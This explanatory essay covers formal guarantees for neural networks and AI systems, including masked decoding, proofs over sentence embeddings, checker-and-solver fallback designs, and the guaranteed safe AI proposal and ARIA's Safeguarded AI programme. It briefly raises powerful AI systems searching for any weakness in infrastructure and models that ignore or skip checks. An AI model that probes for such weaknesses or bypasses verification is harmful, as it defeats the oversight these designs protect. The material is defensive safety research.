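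Barrier proofs also depend on their assumptions. The car with the speed limit v ≤ 0.5(d − 2) never comes within two metres of the wall if d is the true distance. If the sensor overestimates the distance by half a metre, the car stops 1.5 metres from the wall.

A controller can look for such errors by comparing each measurement with the prediction from the equation of motion, and switch to a backup if the difference exceeds what the proof allows. But this check would miss the faulty sensor, because a constant error doesn't affect the measured changes in distance. Detecting that error requires a second, independent sensor. Alternatively, the designer can build the largest possible error into the rule. The limit v ≤ 0.5(d − 2.5), where d is the measured distance, keeps the car at least two metres away even if the sensor overstates the distance by up to half a metre. The car then stops earlier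 than necessary when the sensor is accurate.

### What a guarantee should state

A claim that a model "provably satisfies" a constraint should state the rule, the domain, the arithmetic, the assumptions about the rest of the system and the tool that checked the proof. For DeepSaDe's loan network, such a statement could look like this:

| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Rule | If income is below 5,000 dollars and there is no credit history, "no loan" scores higher than "loan" |
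| Domain | Every feature lies between its smallest and largest value in the training data |
| Arithmetic | Real numbers, with no allowance for rounding in the running network |
| Assumptions | The deployed program scales the features as in training, and nobody has changed the weights since the proof |
| Tool | Interval bound propagation for the earlier layers and the solver Z3 for the last one |

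The entry for the tool should also say which parts a user has to trust. Murray, for example, had a proof assistant check the theorems behind the rounding method, but not the Python program that issues the certificates. TorchLean reduces the trust needed by having Lean check the certificates that outside verifiers produce, so a mistake in one of those verifiers can't by itself create a false guarantee.

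## Can such guarantees cover language models and general AI systems?

The loan network's guarantee is easy to state because its inputs are named quantities, such as income. For language models and other general AI systems, many of the rules people want can't be written as formulas over the model's inputs and outputs, and the models are far too large for today's verifiers. Existing guarantees therefore cover something narrower, such as the format of an answer, a small classifier attached to a language model, or a single program the model has written.

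### Rules without a formula

A vehicle must stop for an object in front of it, but no known formula expresses this rule in terms of pixels, so Goyal and colleagues left it out of their experiments.

A designer could let a trained detector D stand in for the missing condition:

for every image x: if D(x) > 0.5, then f(x) = stop

This rule has the right form, and the program can guarantee it with a simple override that brakes whenever D(x) exceeds 0.5. But if the detector misses a cyclist, the condition is false and the car can drive on without breaking the rule. The proof covers only how the car responds to the detector's output, and only testing can show how often the detector is right.

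Another substitute is a network that generates images. In one set of tasks in the VNN-COMP verification contest, which Ladner and colleagues describe, a generator G turns five numbers into a camera image of a vehicle ahead. One number sets the distance d, and the other four, z, vary the surroundings. The verifier must prove that a second network reads roughly the right distance from the image. A designer could write the stopping rule in the same way:

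for every d up to 10 metres and every z in a box: f(G(d, z)) = stop

The condition is now a plain inequality, and the domain has five dimensions instead of thousands. But the guarantee covers only images that G can produce. If G can't produce a scene with a lorry on its side across the road, the proof doesn't apply to that scene.

With text, the required output can be as hard to define as the condition that determines when a rule applies. "Take two tablets" may be good advice for one patient and dangerous for another, so no formula over the words alone can express "do no harm". For some narrower rules, only the condition is hard to define. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, discuss the legal requirement that a chatbot disclose that it isn't human when a user asks. The right answer is easy to write down, but users can ask in an almost unlimited number of ways, from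 "Are you a Robot?" to "Am I speaking with a person?"

### The size of the models

Language models are transformers, networks whose "attention" layers multiply together values computed from different parts of the input. The 2026 contest included two image classifiers of this type, with two and three layers. Their designers had reduced the number of layers and attention heads because transformers are so difficult to verify. Each classifier has at most 76,000 parameters, whereas a language model with eight billion has more than 100,000 times as many. The two classifiers label only about 60% of ordinary images correctly, and each property covers changes of at most 1/255 in the colour values of one image.

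The number of possible inputs is also a problem. A language model takes in and produces tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^50 possible ten-token prompts. A computer could in principle try them all, but not in any realistic amount of time. The model also produces its reply one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. A proof about a 500-token reply would therefore have to cover 500 linked runs of the network.

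### Guaranteeing the form of an answer

Masking, a form of enforcement layer, guarantees that a language model of any size never outputs a forbidden token. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token, and a program draws one of them. Before the draw, the program can set the probability of every forbidden token to zero and rescale the rest.

Suppose a lender wants every answer to be either "refuse", or "approve" followed by one digit that gives the size of the loan in thousands of dollars. These two patterns form a small grammar, a set of rules that defines which texts are valid.

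| Text so far | Model's probabilities | Permitted next | After masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | maybe 0.5, approve 0.3, refuse 0.2 | approve, refuse | approve 0.6, refuse 0.4 |
| approve | end of text 0.7, "5" 0.2, "2" 0.1 | any digit | "5" 0.67, "2" 0.33 |
| approve 5 | end of text 1 | end of text | end of text 1 |

The program permits a token only if some valid answer starts with the text so far plus that token, and it lets the text end only when the answer is complete. Every answer the model finishes is therefore valid, whatever the model's weights or the prompt. If a length limit cuts the model off, the answer may be incomplete.

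The grammar guarantees only the form of the output, so it allows "Approve 5" even if the applicant has no income. If the program also receives income and credit history as numbers, it can forbid "approve" whenever the loan rule applies, so the rule holds for every application. But if the income appears only in a letter from the applicant, a model has to read the letter first, and the guarantee depends on the model reading it correctly.

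Masking can also change which answer is more likely. Suppose the model always ends the text after "refuse" or after a digit. Without masking, it produces "refuse" with probability 0.2 and a valid approval with probability 0.3 · 0.3 = 0.09, so about 69% of its valid answers are refusals. With masking, it approves 60% of the time. The mask removes the model's most likely continuation after "approve" but doesn't lower the probability of "approve" to account for this. The lender could instead generate whole answers without masking and discard the invalid ones. This preserves the relative probabilities of the valid answers, but here it takes about 3.4 attempts on average to get one.

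### Proofs about sentence embeddings

The safeNLP tasks in the verification contest come closer to proving something about meaning. They use a language model called Sentence-BERT to turn each sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for sentences with similar meanings. A much smaller network, with 30 inputs, 128 ReLU neurons and two outputs, then classifies the embedding. One version recognises questions about whether the user is talking to a machine, and the other recognises medical questions.

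For each question in the data, the designers generated variants with the same meaning by changing characters and words and by asking another language model to rephrase it. They took the smallest box that contains the embeddings of all the variants. The verifier has to prove that the small network gives every point in this box the right label. The contest includes 1,080 properties of this kind, each with a time limit of 20 seconds.

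A box covered by a proof can leave out some phrasings of a question and include sentences that mean something else. Suppose embeddings had only two dimensions and three phrasings of "Are you a robot?" lay at (0.2, 0.3), (0.3, 0.5) and (0.4, 0.7). The box around them runs from 0.2 to 0.4 in the first dimension and from 0.3 to 0.7 in the second. A fourth phrasing at (0.45, 0.6) lies outside the box, so the proof doesn't cover it. A question about something else could lie inside the box at (0.35, 0.4), and the proof would then guarantee that the network gets that question wrong.

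In a real example from Casadio and colleagues, a user says they like chatting to humans and asks whether the chatbot is one. A language model rephrased the message to ask whether the chatbot enjoys conversation, which removed the question about its identity. If the embedding of the new question lies in the box, a successful proof guarantees the wrong output for that question.

Most points in a box also don't correspond to any sentence. Casadio and colleagues found that smaller regions are easier to prove but contain fewer new sentences. Boxes built from rephrased sentences were easier to prove and contained more new sentences than regions of a fixed shape around each sentence. Training the classifier on these boxes made more of them provable.

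A chatbot can still use these proofs. When a message arrives, the program can compute its embedding and check whether the embedding lies in a proved box. If it does, the classifier is certain to give it that box's label, and the program can respond with a fixed disclosure. Other messages have no guarantee. The proof also doesn't cover the large model that computes the embeddings or the model that writes the chatbot's other replies.

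### Checking the product instead of the model

For some tasks, nobody needs a proof about the language model, because a separate program can check each thing it produces. Suppose a model writes a short program, clip(z), that returns 1 if z is above 1 and returns z otherwise. It also writes a proof of the statement

for every z: clip(z) ≤ 1

The proof has two cases. If z is above 1, the result is 1. Otherwise, the result is z, which is at most 1. A proof checker confirms that each step follows from the rules of logic and rejects the proof if the model has made a mistake.

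This guarantee has the same "for every" form as a domain constraint, but it covers every input to one program, not every prompt to the language model. Even if the model produces nonsense for the next request, the proof of clip is still valid. The user has to trust the checker, which can be small, and the statement of what the program should do. That statement can be too weak. For example, a sorting program that always returns an empty list satisfies "the output is in ascending order".

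People proved large programs correct long before language models could help. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) cites CompCert, a verified compiler from 2005 for the programming language C. The obstacle was the amount of work. The proof for seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

Language models are quickly reducing that work. In late 2025, the newsletter *Can we secure AI with formal methods* reported on a test in which models had to write programs that provably satisfy a given formal specification. They succeeded on 27% of tasks in the language Lean, 44% in Verus and 82% in Dafny. Failed attempts use computing time but don't weaken the guarantee, because the checker rejects them. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic uses Claude to formalize proof of Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic used its model Claude to produce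 a computer-checkable version of the theorem's proof. The original proof is 129 pages long and took experts months to verify.

### A checker on every path

Kong and colleagues argue in their August 2026 position paper that this kind of checking should be mandatory under three conditions: the constraints are explicit, checking an answer is cheap compared with finding one, and violations are costly. Their design is

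output = the model's answer, if the checker accepts it
output = the answer of an exact solver, otherwise

Before falling back on the solver, the program can send the model a description of the errors in its answer and have it try again. Every output has either passed the checker or come from a solver that returns only valid answers, so no output can break the constraints, however unreliable the model is.

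Language models can already call a solver when they need one, but Kong and colleagues argue that this is not enough, because a model may answer without calling the solver, translate the problem incorrectly, or ignore a result that contradicts its own answer. In their design, the surrounding program runs the check, so the model cannot skip it or ignore the result. An incorrect translation is still dangerous if the checker uses it too.

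They also address the objection that larger models will eventually make checkers unnecessary. They argue that a neural network must be wrong on some input for any computable function it approximates. This is too strong, because a small ReLU network can compute some functions exactly, as the earlier tent-shaped example does. They also argue that average accuracy can't show whether a particular answer is valid. This holds however good models become, and a check that takes little compute settles whether the answer is valid.

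Sudoku, the main test case, shows the guarantee clearly but does not show why a neural network is needed. A good network still failed on 10.5% of unfamiliar puzzles, which the solver would handle. The solver takes about 42 microseconds on even the hardest puzzles, while a single run of a network takes about 10 milliseconds, so a user might as well send every puzzle to the solver. The network is more useful when the puzzle arrives as a photograph or when exact solving is slow. With a photograph, the guarantee covers only the digits as the network read them.

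Some of Kong and colleagues' other examples are weaker than certification. Feedback from tests raised a model's success rate on a set of programming problems from 80% to 91%, but passing tests doesn't prove that a program is correct. In theorem proving, by contrast, a system that had the Lean checker approve every step solved 95% of a set of problems, and each accepted proof is valid. Kong and colleagues concede that many real constraints are only partly known, and recommend enforcing the known ones exactly. In drug design, for instance, a program can enforce the rules of chemical bonding while a network estimates toxicity.

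### Guaranteed safe AI

In 2024, David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed extending such checks to the effects of AI systems on the world. Their approach, which they call "guaranteed safe AI", has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

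In the small example of the car that must stay two metres from a wall, the world model is the equation of motion with the strength of the brakes, the specification is d ≥ 2, and the proof is the barrier argument. For larger systems, the specification would usually limit a probability. For a power grid controller, it might require that the controller's plan raise the probability of a blackout by at most one in a million compared with taking no action. The proposal also allows verifiers that calculate such a probability with a known error rate instead of giving a complete proof.

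*Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk by Zac Hatfield-Dodds, objects that this only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the world model matches the real world closely enough. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the effort on asking directly what could go wrong. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) adds that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of formal rules, and that even with such rules, collecting accurate enough data would be very hard. It concludes that people should be extremely sceptical of promises of strong guarantees against major AI threats in the near term. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by one of the proposal's authors, calls these the two most substantive critiques.

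Supporters reply that today's infrastructure works because it mostly faces human attackers. They argue that only a proof covering every available line of attack gives enough assurance against powerful AI systems that search for any weakness. This is a reason to want such proofs, but it isn't evidence that anyone can build the world models they require.

A more direct reply is that a world model can include a margin for its own errors. *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, 2026) describes plans for models that include uncertainty nobody can express as a single probability, and for monitors that compare observations with the model while the system runs. In the car example, the designer would assume a range of braking strengths instead of one value. This works if the range is known and fairly narrow. Nobody has comparable limits for a question such as whether biological advice could help someone start an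 epidemic, and a range wide enough to be safe might rule out almost every useful answer.

The disagreement is therefore mostly about which systems people can model well enough. Supporters' best evidence comes from software. Ammann cites a programme run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, in which verified components such as seL4 withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a helicopter with people on board. The model in that case mainly had to describe a computer, whose behaviour engineers had designed and documented.

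### ARIA's programme

The largest test of the idea has moved towards software. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has put £59 million into *Safeguarded AI*, a programme that started in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027. ARIA originally planned to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would understand and reduce the risks of other AI agents and provide quantitative guarantees like those for nuclear power and passenger aviation. The plan included £18 million for a non-profit organisation to develop the necessary machine learning.

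ARIA cancelled that part in November 2025. Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose models were improving faster than expected and would probably acquire the required skills without special funding. The £18 million went to tools for writing, storing and checking formal models and proofs. ARIA later dropped a planned funding call for applications in physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect connections between parts of critical infrastructure, such as power grids and water systems.

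Ammann, who now directs the programme, writes that international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. The programme now aims to let large numbers of AI agents produce verified software and, later, verified control systems. One project's team has interviewed more than 80 specialists in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of their processes. In 2026, ARIA invited bids from teams to build and verify security-critical components and from other teams to attack them.

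As machines take over the proofs, Ammann expects trust in the results to depend mainly on the specifications and assumptions, which people still have to understand and check. The programme is therefore developing ways for people to find hidden assumptions and missing cases. How much AI can help remains an open question, because it depends on how reliable the AI systems are. A proof checker can reject an invalid proof, but it can't detect that an AI-drafted specification omits an important case.
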